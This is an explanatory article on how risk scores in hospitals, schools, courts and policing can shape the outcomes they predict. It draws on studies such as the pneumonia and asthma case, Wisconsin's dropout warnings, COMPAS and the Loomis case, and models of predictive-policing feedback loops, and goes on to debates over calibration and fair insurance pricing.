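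Apparent success then leads people to rely on the predictions more, which King and Mertens say can happen in two ways. Doctors at the cancer centre might see the higher AUC and start to follow the score in cases where they used to use their own judgement, so more decisions depend on the same score. Or the analysts might use the new survival records to refit the score, which changes the predictions themselves. In neither case is the apparent success evidence that the original decision was right. The same is true when doctors withdraw life support because of a poor prognosis, since the patient's death removes any chance of finding out that the prognosis was wrong.

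King and Mertens use a broader definition than Merton's. They don't require the prediction to be false at first, and they include cases in which the outcome would have happened anyway for another reason. For example, a high interest rate may cause a borrower to default, when at a low rate she would have lost her job and defaulted a month later. Counting every default that a high rate causes would therefore overstate how many a lender could prevent by charging less.

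Their argument fits yes-or-no predictions better than probabilities. A captain who expects high crime in an area and finds it there has nothing more to check. But when a centre predicts that 40% of patients will survive and only 20% do, the gap shows that the prediction was wrong, even though it correctly pointed to poor survival. The gap lasts only until someone refits the score. If software does this automatically every month, the centre's staff may never see it.

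## What happens when a score decides who gets treatment or support?

Hospitals and schools use risk scores to decide whom to help. A good score can look wrong when the high-risk patients it identifies are treated successfully and do better than predicted. If a bad policy withholds treatment from patients with poor prospects, their poor outcomes can seem to justify it.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with hypothetical cases. The first involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and can cause serious complications, so a hospital decides not to offer it to anyone with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model fitted to records from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. For the next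 five years the hospital refuses ECMO to patients like her, and they die. When analysts refit the model to the new records, it estimates a 0% chance for the next such patient. ECMO may have improved, but the hospital can't find out because it no longer tries it on these patients.

The cutoff would be a poor way to ration ECMO even if the 9% were right, because very ill patients with a low chance of survival may still benefit from treatment. Suppose 9% of transplant patients survive with ECMO and none without it, while in another group 60% survive with it and 55% without it. ECMO saves nine lives per hundred patients in the first group and five in the second, but under the cutoff only the second group gets it.

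In the other hypothetical case, a model gives a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a high risk score for developing dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors immediately give her fluids and hydrocortisone, and her blood pressure stays at a safe level. As with the readmission calls, successful treatment makes the score look too high, and doctors may stop trusting it.

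Balcarcel and colleagues recommend measuring how often clinicians follow a model's advice. When fewer patients fall ill than predicted, the treatment may be working if clinicians nearly always follow the advice. If they mostly ignore it, the model probably overestimates the risk.

### After a cardiac arrest

Doctors face a real version of the ECMO problem when a patient stays in a coma after they restart her heart. They judge her chance of recovery from her reflexes, brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. If the outlook seems very poor, they may agree with her family to withdraw life support, and she usually dies soon afterwards.

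Withdrawing life support because of a bad test result makes it hard to measure how often such results are wrong. Suppose 100 patients have a bad result and 10 of them would wake up if kept on life support long enough. If doctors withdraw it from all 100, nobody wakes up and the test appears never to be wrong. If they withdraw it from 80, without knowing which patients would have recovered, about two of the other 20 wake up, and the error rate appears to be 2% instead of 10%.

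Researchers can hide a new test's results from the doctors treating the patient, so that the results can't affect the decision to withdraw life support. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the doctors may still withdraw it after seeing other bad signs that tend to accompany a bad result. Hospitals that rarely withdraw life support provide better evidence, since more of their patients live long enough to show whether the test was right. Doctors commonly wait at least three days and combine several tests before judging a patient's chances of recovery, partly because sedatives can make the brain look more damaged than it is.

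### Why asthma seemed to protect people

Treatment can distort a model even if nobody has used a score before. In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma were less likely to die.

In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, they usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of the others. A later account, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, presents this as the doctors' probable explanation and adds that people with asthma may notice breathing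 trouble and seek care sooner. Under either explanation, sending these patients home would be dangerous.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that the problem arose because the model estimated a patient's chance of survival with the usual hospital care, while doctors wanted to know her chance if they sent her home. That requires a prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's outcome if doctors take a stated action. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two chances would be similar for low-risk patients, but this was false for patients with asthma. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) calls the first kind of estimate a risk "under current care" and warns against treating patients less because that risk is low, since the care may be keeping it low.

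In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the pneumonia model is correct for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, and patients with asthma do survive more often under that care.

The 1990s team never used its most accurate models, neural networks, on patients. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But the researchers couldn't see what other misleading patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression, where they could correct the weight on asthma by hand. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to records of 14,199 patients. In that model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers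 suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again the reason.

Lasko and colleagues object that after a few weights are changed, the model still predicts the wrong thing. This seems right, because people will correct only the patterns that look strange. If intensive care had lowered asthma patients' risk only to the average, the model would have given asthma no weight, and probably nobody would have noticed.

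If a hospital had used the model to send patients with asthma home, more of them would have died than the model predicted. The hospital could have discovered the mistake from its own records, but only after the deaths. In the ECMO case, the deaths match the prediction, so the records show no sign of a mistake.

### Updating a score that works

When a score no longer matches outcomes, the usual remedy is to fit a new one to recent records. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this "naive" if the old score influenced those records and the new score simply replaces it. They compare it to deciding that nobody needs a flu vaccine because vaccination has made flu rare.

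Naive updating can also move help away from the people who benefit from it. Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients each and can phone only 100 people after they go home. Calls cut readmissions in group A from 30% to 10%, but group B's rate is 20% with or without them. The hospital phones the group with the higher score and refits the scores after each round of calls.

| Round | Score for group A | Score for group B | Group that gets calls | Total readmissions |
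|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | A | 30 |
| 2 | 10% | 20% | B | 50 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | A | 30 |

The scores for group A alternate forever. Liley and colleagues prove that this can also happen without a cutoff, if patients' risk responds strongly enough to the score. Even when the scores settle, they don't generally lead to the best use of limited help.

They also show that a better fitting method can produce a score that performs worse. In the example, a careless analyst might lower group A's score only to 25% after the first round. Group A would keep its calls and 10% would return, so the score would be wrong by 15 points. A careful analyst would lower the score to 10%. Group A would then lose its calls and 30% would return, so the score would be wrong by 20 points.

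One remedy is a "hold-out set", a random group of patients for whom the hospital calculates no score. Their records would show that 30% of group A return without calls, but these patients would miss out on calls that work. Another remedy is to use the old score alongside the new one. The hospital would continue to phone group A because of its original score of 30%, and use the new scores of 10% and 20% only to decide who should get extra help.

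### Models that alter each other's records

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated these effects using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death and assumed that doctors who acted on its warnings prevented some of the deaths it had correctly predicted. They changed those patients' records from death to survival, retrained the model and repeated the process. After each update they set the alarm threshold so the model would catch 90% of deaths.

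Retraining led to more false alarms. When doctors prevented just 5% of the correctly predicted deaths, one round of retraining reduced specificity, the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm, from 44% to 27%. False alarms therefore rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. Specificity varied a lot between rounds, so the average is a better guide. Average specificity fell from 60% to 48% when doctors prevented 5% of these deaths, and to 41% when they prevented half.

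A second simulation tested whether using one model could degrade the data used to train another. Doctors first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of 1,074 deaths in the records available for training a later mortality model, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented an injury, the records no longer included 185 of those deaths. Using the kidney model lowered the later model's specificity from 63% to 54%, but lowered its AUC only from 0.86 to 0.83. A hospital that monitored only the AUC could easily overlook the extra false alarms.

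In the third simulation, doctors used both models at once. Acting on one warning changes a patient's condition, so a prediction that the other model made earlier may no longer apply. When doctors acted on 10% of correct predictions, they invalidated 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions out of 23,053. At 75%, they invalidated 5,841 and 6,962.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the published study's ranges for the three simulations. Specificity fell by 9% to 39% after one retraining and by 8% to 15% for the later mortality model. Using two models together reduced their effective accuracy, which counts only predictions that still apply, by 1% to 28%.

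These figures depend on how the researchers changed the records. In the first two simulations, they also assumed that staff would neglect some patients whom the model rated as safe, and that 1% of those who would otherwise have done well would die. Such deaths are almost impossible to predict, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must raise many more alarms to include them. This may explain part of the fall in specificity, although Vaid and colleagues say that retraining damages models even without neglect. They tried leaving out patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction and, separately, marking those patients in the data, but neither method fully repaired the models. Both also require hospitals to record when a prediction changed someone's care.

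### Scores in real hospitals

Real scores often drift toward overestimating risk, as they would if treatment were successful. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish records, its average predicted risk was 5.6% in 2001, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, but only 2.8% died.

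Anaesthesia, surgery and care after operations had all improved, so we can't assume that EuroSCORE prevented those deaths. These improvements may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on sicker patients. Models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals drifted in the same way between 2003 and 2012, even though researchers had only tested them on past records, where they couldn't have changed anyone's treatment.

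Updating a model can help when something other than its score has made it less accurate. *From model failure to system harm*, published in 2026, cites a study in which updating improved a kidney-injury model. It also reports that false positives increased over time in a model the Veterans Health Administration had deployed nationally. The increase could mean that the model had deteriorated, or that staff had used its warnings to prevent harm.

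A randomised trial can distinguish these possibilities by comparing patients' outcomes in wards that use a score with those in wards that don't. If 25% of high-risk sepsis patients develop low blood pressure in wards that use the score and 60% do in the others, the score is useful however inaccurate it looks. Such trials take years, and treatment may have changed by the time they finish. In 2025, Balcarcel and colleagues found little evidence that intensive-care models had improved patients' outcomes. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review of trial designs, quotes a forty-year-old complaint that few computer programs had an active role in advising doctors, and says the complaint is still valid.

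### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

An accurate score can also change very little. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each public middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts about the student, school and district. It labelled students as low, moderate or high risk, and the state advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first.

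In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. The scores ranked the students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and under 70% of those at high risk.

However, the scores consistently and badly understated the chance of graduating. White students with an actual 80% chance of graduating had scores of about 35%, while other students with the same chance scored about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have helped White students before equally at-risk students of other races. Effective help would also make the scores look too pessimistic by raising graduation rates, but it's very unlikely to explain the 45-point gap for White students.

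To test whether the labels helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff. A student got the high-risk label if her score, plus a margin of about three points, was below 78.5%. Students at 78.4% and 78.6% on this adjusted scale should be almost identical apart from their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be evidence that the label made a difference.

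| Change in label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

A gain of 4.8 points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect or a small harmful one. The design doesn't measure the effect on students far below the cutoff, who might respond differently to help. It would also miss any benefit if teachers looked at the scores and ignored the labels.

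A label can help a student only if someone acts on it. About two-thirds of districts logged on to see the predictions each year, and the estimates in the table come only from those districts. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no set instructions for responding to a score and didn't systematically record what they did. So if the labels had no effect, researchers can't tell whether schools offered no extra help or offered help that didn't work.

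Randomised trials of similar systems have found modest benefits. One trial included 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites the same trial as evidence that these systems can also reduce course failure. One year was too short to show whether more students graduated.

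Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the state's data and another only on facts about schools, districts and communities, such as school size and local income. The 11% of students with the lowest predictions from the full model had a graduation rate of 61%, compared with 68% for the 11% ranked lowest by the other model. The researchers argue that help which adds five percentage points to anyone's chance of graduating would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, because both graduation rates have room to rise by that much.

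That argument depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If help instead prevented one in eight failures to graduate on time, it would add 4.9 points in the first group and 4.0 in the second, and the individual scores would have some value. The school-level model also overlooks struggling students in successful schools, but it needs less personal data and can direct money towards measures that individual scores cannot, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level model offered a "much more actionable way" to improve graduation.

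Wisconsin is heavily segregated by income and race, which is why a student's school is such a strong predictor of dropping out. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. The state could have identified those schools from their graduation rates, without scoring individual students.

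## What happens when a score decides who is detained or policed?

Wisconsin, whose schools used risk scores to offer students help, has also used them in its courts to help decide whom to send to prison. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2024), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that such a score can help cause the crimes it predicts, because a high score makes prison more likely and prison can make a person more likely to commit crimes after release.

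In a hypothetical case, police arrest Tyler, an 18-year-old with no criminal record, for possessing drugs with intent to sell. Because he gets a high risk score, the judge rules out probation and sentences him to five years in prison. There, a cellmate extorts money from him, and he joins a gang for protection. Within six months of his release, he shoots and kills a man during a robbery for the gang. The score correctly predicted that Tyler would reoffend, but he would never have met the gang if the judge had given him probation.

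Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call this a "proof-of-concept" and don't try to identify real cases. The size of the effect across a group of defendants is the score's effect on imprisonment multiplied by imprisonment's effect on reoffending. If a high score sends 6 more people in every 100 to prison, and prison makes each of them 10 percentage points more likely to reoffend, the score adds 0.6 reoffenders per 100 defendants. If prison makes people less likely to reoffend, the score is self-defeating.

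### The sentence of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from one to ten using their criminal files and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales: pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

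The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. When the judge ruled out probation, he nevertheless mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. He said that together these suggested Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision.

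Loomis appealed, partly because the formula was a trade secret and he couldn't check its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within limits, and that the score had not determined Loomis's sentence because other factors supported it. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel), those limits include that judges must get written warnings about the tool's weaknesses and may not use a score to lengthen or shorten a sentence.

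The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that he should also have asked what he would have done if the scores had been low. This is a good reply because a score that contradicts a judge's view could make him reconsider, even if one that confirms it may change nothing. Nobody can rerun the hearing with different scores, so the case can't establish how much they mattered.

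### Judges on either side of a cutoff

Virginia provides better evidence, because its judges sentenced many people with almost identical scores. In 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences who would normally have gone to jail or prison. It recommended an alternative, such as probation or a shorter sentence, for those who scored below a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

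So the first link exists, but it is weak. Fewer than half of the people the state recommended for an alternative got one. Judges were especially lenient with defendants under 23, who tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more. If judges had followed the recommendations fully, the incarceration gap between younger and older defendants would have moved against the young by 15 points, but it moved by only 4. One Virginia judge said of the scores, "I also don't go to psychics". The difference at the cutoff shrank within a couple of years and was often too small to detect after that.

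Scores can also make judges more lenient. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences for those with high scores but didn't recommend shorter ones for anyone. People just above a cutoff got longer sentences, but sentences for rape fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores made leniency less politically risky for judges, who could point to the score if the person committed another crime.

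Esthappan (2024) found in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that judges used scores selectively at bail hearings, which often last only a few minutes. He interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts. One admitted citing a low score to justify releasing someone whose victim wanted him locked up. Another described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal history. In court, the same judge detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Several judges feared newspaper stories about people they had released, but they faced no similar criticism for detaining someone who would have done no harm.

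A judge who cites a score after making up her mind hasn't been influenced by it. Interviews can't show how often this happens, because judges may not know themselves, but they suggest why the effect of a score varies so much from court to court. Esthappan notes that Kentucky judges' use of scores rose sharply when court administrators backed the scores and fell again when that support faded.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

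The Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion cites a warning from the American Bar Association that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if they are held with higher-risk ones. Prison can also break up families and make it harder to find work and housing afterwards.

Much of the evidence that Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite comes from comparing people who were in custody with similar people who weren't. For example, *The Benefits of Early Release from Pretrial Detention*, published by the American pretrial policy project APPR, reports that people held for at least seven days before trial were 39% more likely to have a new arrest than similar people held for less than a day. But people who look similar in a database may have looked different to the judge. If judges detain those who seem most dangerous, custody will appear to cause crime even when it has no effect.

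Researchers can estimate how imprisonment affects reoffending when courts assign cases to judges by chance. Suppose strict judges imprison 60% of defendants and lenient ones imprison 40%. Both see the same mix of people, so any difference in later crime comes from the judges' decisions. If 52% of the strict judges' defendants reoffend and 50% of the lenient judges' do, then imprisoning 20 more people in every 100 has produced 2 more reoffenders. Dividing 2 by 20 gives an average increase of 10 percentage points in the chance of reoffending for each additional person imprisoned. The estimate applies only to people whose sentence depends on which judge they get, and it assumes that strict judges don't affect reoffending in other ways, such as by imposing larger fines.

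Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues (2020) used this method in Norway and found, in *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment*, that prison reduced the chance of reoffending within five years by 29 percentage points. An ordinary comparison of the same defendants suggested that prison increased it. The entire reduction came from people who had no job beforehand. Prison made them much more likely to take part in job training and raised their employment rate by 36 percentage points within five years. People who had been working, about half the sample, became no less likely to reoffend, and many lost their jobs.

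American results are more mixed. *How Does Incarceration Affect Reoffending?* (Rose and Shem-Tov, 2021) studied North Carolina using cutoffs in the state's sentencing rules instead of differences between judges. The state gives defendants points for past convictions. Someone convicted of first-degree burglary is 30 percentage points more likely to be locked up with five points than with four, and the extra point may depend on whether a court dealt with two old misdemeanours in the same week or in consecutive weeks. A year in prison reduced the chance of a new arrest within five years of sentencing by 6.65 percentage points, or 13%. But the paper also mentions a study of judges in Texas that found prison increased reoffending.

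The best-known study of detention before trial, published in 2018 by the economists Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang, compared strict and lenient bail judges in Philadelphia and Miami. According to their main crime figures, quoted in *Evaluating the Costs and Benefits of Pretrial Detention and Release*, releasing a defendant raised the chance of a new arrest before the case ended by 13.4 percentage points, because someone in jail can't commit crimes outside it. Release also lowered the chance of an arrest after the case ended by 15 points, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

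### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because researchers start counting at different times. In North Carolina, the count began at sentencing, so it included months when some people were in prison and had little chance to offend. From the third year on, people who had been to prison offended at the same monthly rate as those who had not. Prison had prevented some crime while people were held, but it did not reduce their offending afterwards. In Norway, by contrast, people offended less even after their release.

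Many risk scores forecast what happens after release. Virginia's score, for example, estimated the chance of a new felony conviction within three years of release. Such a forecast is self-fulfilling only if custody makes people more likely to offend after they get out. Crimes that prison prevents in the meantime don't count. By this test, pretrial detention is more likely than prison to make the forecast come true.

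The effect of custody on later crime also depends on its conditions. Norwegian prisons spend heavily on education and training, while someone waiting in an American jail for a bail hearing may lose a job and get nothing in return. Charles Loeffler and Daniel Nagin reviewed studies of this kind in 2022 and found that most detected little effect of prison on reoffending. Those that found reductions mostly came from places that emphasised rehabilitation, and those that found increases came from places that didn't. Most studies of pretrial detention found that it increased crime after release, but *Pretrial Detention and Bail* lists two that found an increase and two that found none.

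Stevenson and Doleac tested both links together in Virginia. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven. The high-risk label may therefore have been self-defeating there, at least if the follow-up period includes time in custody. The 8-point drop seems too large to come only from locking more people up, since the label led to jail or prison for only about 6 more people in 100. Longer sentences for others, or chance, might account for some of the difference, and new felony convictions did not differ significantly. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable gain in public safety from using the scores.

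### Old sentences in a new score

Even if scores have little effect on judges, judges' past decisions can affect scores. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen imagine judges who wrongly believe that men are more likely to reoffend than women. Suppose that anyone has a 30% chance of reoffending after probation and a 40% chance after prison, and that the judges imprison 80 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women. Then 38% of the men and 32% of the women reoffend. A developer who studies these records will find that men are riskier and give them higher scores. If judges use those scores, they will keep sending more men to prison, and the gap will remain.

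An analyst could detect this by comparing men and women who got the same sentence, because the difference disappears within that group. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen know of no risk tool whose developers have accounted for this. The developers of COMPAS drew on a British score whose own developers acknowledged that it ignored any effect of the sentence on reoffending. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want tools to give separate forecasts for prison and probation, as part of a standard they call explainability-in-context.

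The same mechanism has the opposite effect where prison reduces reoffending. If the chance of reoffending were 20% after prison, men would appear lower-risk than women, just as pneumonia patients with asthma appeared lower-risk because they got intensive care.

### When only the record changes

All these studies measure arrests, charges, convictions or returns to prison, not crime itself. Someone on probation can go to prison for breaking its rules without committing a new offence. This may be why a year in prison in North Carolina cut returns to prison within five years by 14.76 percentage points but new arrests by only 6.65.

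Detention can also add to a person's record without changing her behavior. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that people held before trial were more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Someone in jail may accept a plea bargain that gets her home sooner, even if the case against her is weak. That conviction raises her next risk score.

Police patrols can have a similar effect on the records of a whole district. In 2018, Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled this with an urn. The urn contains a ball for each crime on record in two districts, North and South. Every day a police commander draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to the district it represents and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the commander adds another ball for that district.

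Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district, but the old records contain 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. If police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crimes, North gets about 60% of the patrols and so produces about 60% of the new records. Luck may shift the proportions early on, but they have no tendency to move towards 50%, and the police never learn that patrols are equally likely to discover crime in both districts.

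If the districts do differ in crime, the urn exaggerates the difference. If the chance of discovering a crime is 20% in North and 10% in South, and the urn starts with 10 balls for each, then by the time it holds 900 balls, about 810 will typically be for North. North will then get 90% of the patrols although it has only twice as much crime as South, and its share will keep growing towards 100%.

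Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some discoveries from the district that police visit more. In the two-district case, the commander adds a ball for a crime discovered in North with a probability equal to South's current share of the balls, and for a crime discovered in South with a probability equal to North's share. Of 1,000 patrols, 900 go to North and discover about 180 crimes, while 100 go to South and discover about 10. Keeping a tenth of North's discoveries and nine tenths of South's gives 18 and 9, which is the true ratio of two to one. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the patrols go, but Ensign and colleagues found that these reports couldn't remove it entirely.

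Nobody's behaviour changes in this model, since the chance of finding a crime stays fixed. If patrols deter crime, sending more to North could reduce crime there and partly correct the records.

### Oakland and Chicago

In 2016, the statistician Kristian Lum and William Isaac, a doctoral student in political science, applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Following its forecasts would have sent officers mostly to poorer, largely non-white areas where police had already recorded many drug crimes, and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Survey data, however, suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would discover 20% more crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm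 predicted with increasing confidence that crime was concentrated there.

This was a simulation, and drug crime is close to a worst case, because police usually learn about it by looking for it. PredPol said it left drug offences out of its forecasts. PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and two colleagues later reported on an experiment in Los Angeles in which officers followed the algorithm on some days and human analysts on others, chosen at random. The racial make-up of the people arrested was about the same under both. This is some evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, but the analysts may have been relying on the same skewed records.

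In 2013 Chicago's police drew up a list of 426 residents they thought most likely to be involved in gun violence, largely because police had arrested them with people who were later murdered, or with associates of such people. Local commanders were supposed to take preventive action. Jessica Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

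Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects. If so, the list changed who got arrested, but not necessarily who fired a gun. Matching can't rule out that people on the list were already more involved in violence. Either way, a police chief who judged the list by later arrests would have thought it worked very well.

### When profiling increases crime

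The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that police can increase total crime by targeting a group, even if that group does offend more. When police shift their searches toward one group, people outside it are less likely to be caught. If those people respond by offending much more, while the targeted group hardly changes its behavior, total crime rises.

Suppose police have time for 4,000 searches across two groups of 20,000 people each, and catch every offender they search. At first they search 10% of each group, and 8% of group A and 4% of group B offend. They then search 15% of A and 5% of B. In this example, each extra percentage point of searching lowers offending by 0.1 points in A, whose members have fewer legal ways to earn money, and by 0.3 points in B.

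| | Searches | Offenders | Offenders caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, equal searching | 2,000 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Group B, equal searching | 2,000 | 800 | 80 |
| Group A, with profiling | 3,000 | 1,500 | 225 |
| Group B, with profiling | 1,000 | 1,100 | 55 |

The number of offenders rises from 2,400 to 2,600, but the police would see their searches succeed 7% of the time instead of 6%. They would also see A's share of the people they catch rise from 67% to 80%, even though its share of offenders has fallen from 67% to 58%. A risk score fitted to these arrests would direct even more searches at A.

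The argument fails if A responds as strongly as B. If each one-point change in the search rate changed the offending rate by 0.2 points in both groups, A would have 200 fewer offenders and B would have 200 more, leaving the total unchanged. If A responded more than B, profiling would reduce crime. Economists usually measure such responses in percentages. Because A starts with twice as many offenders, a small shift in searches increases crime only if A's percentage response is less than half of B's. There is little good evidence on how different groups respond, so Harcourt's argument shows that profiling can increase crime but not that it usually does.

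It also leaves out what happens to the people the police catch. Profiling catches 40 more offenders in this example, and if custody stopped each of them from committing more than five further offences, that would outweigh the 200 extra offenders. The argument also depends on people in B noticing that police search them less often, because otherwise they have no new reason to offend.

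## Is a calibrated score fair if it helped to create the difference it reports?

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool that scored Eric Loomis, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that COMPAS was about equally well calibrated for both, meaning that at each score, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended.

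Both sides could be right. Computer scientists proved the same year that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average in both groups among future reoffenders and the same average in both groups among non-reoffenders. So anyone who wants a fair score has to decide which of these properties matter.

### Coins in two rooms

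The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with an example about coins. Everyone gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. The best way to predict whose coin will land heads is to read each label and predict heads if it is above 50%. This method doesn't treat anyone unfairly for being in a particular room.

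| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the 20 coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong predictions among the 10 that land tails | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong predictions among the 10 that land heads | 1 | 4 |

The labels are calibrated in both rooms, but the errors are unequal because room B has more coins that are hard to predict. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this method violates all of them except calibration within groups. He concludes that the other ten can't be necessary for fairness.

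One fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it, so Hedden's argument against the other ten criteria is strong. His example gives less support to calibration, because meeting a criterion in one fair case doesn't show that fairness requires it. Hedden favors calibration because he thinks a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to, but he thinks calibration probably isn't enough for fairness by itself.

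A coin's label also has no effect on how it lands. Suppose instead that putting a 75% label on an ordinary coin weighted it so that it landed heads 75% of the time. Every label would be calibrated, and whoever handed out the labels would have decided who was likely to get heads. Hedden acknowledges that his rooms, unlike race or gender, have no influence on how people behave. *People are not coins* (2022) argues in reply to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

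Hedden could answer that the prediction is still fair and that any unfairness lies in how an institution uses it. This answer works for a lender, which could calculate a default score and still charge everyone the same rate. It is harder to apply to an insurance premium, which is both an estimate of risk and the price charged for it.

### What insurers mean by a fair price

Insurers argued about this long before computer scientists did. Many insurers defend actuarial fairness, the principle that each person's premium should equal the expected loss of the risk class the insurer puts them in. They say it limits adverse selection and rewards people for taking care.

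*Adverse Selection Spirals* (De Jong and Ferris, 2006) describes a life insurance fund that Charles Povey set up in London in 1706. Subscribers all paid the same and could insure anyone's life. Many chose people who were already dying, and the fund closed within a few years. But the paper also reports the complaint that actuaries "cry wolf" about adverse selection. When British insurers asked to use genetic test results, they couldn't say whether going without them would cost the industry £1 or £1 billion.

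In *Premium Justice*, Pantin (2025) agrees that adverse selection can't justify opposing every common premium, and offers an egalitarian argument for pricing by risk. Charles has a genetic disease and expects $5,000 of medical costs this year, while David expects $3,500. Each would pay up to 25% more than his expected costs for insurance. If both pay the average, $4,250, Charles pays $2,000 less than the most he would have paid, and David pays $125 less. If each pays his own expected costs, Charles gains $1,250 and David gains $875. Pantin argues that neither has a greater claim to the gain from pooling their risks, so pricing by risk is fairer because it splits that gain more equally.

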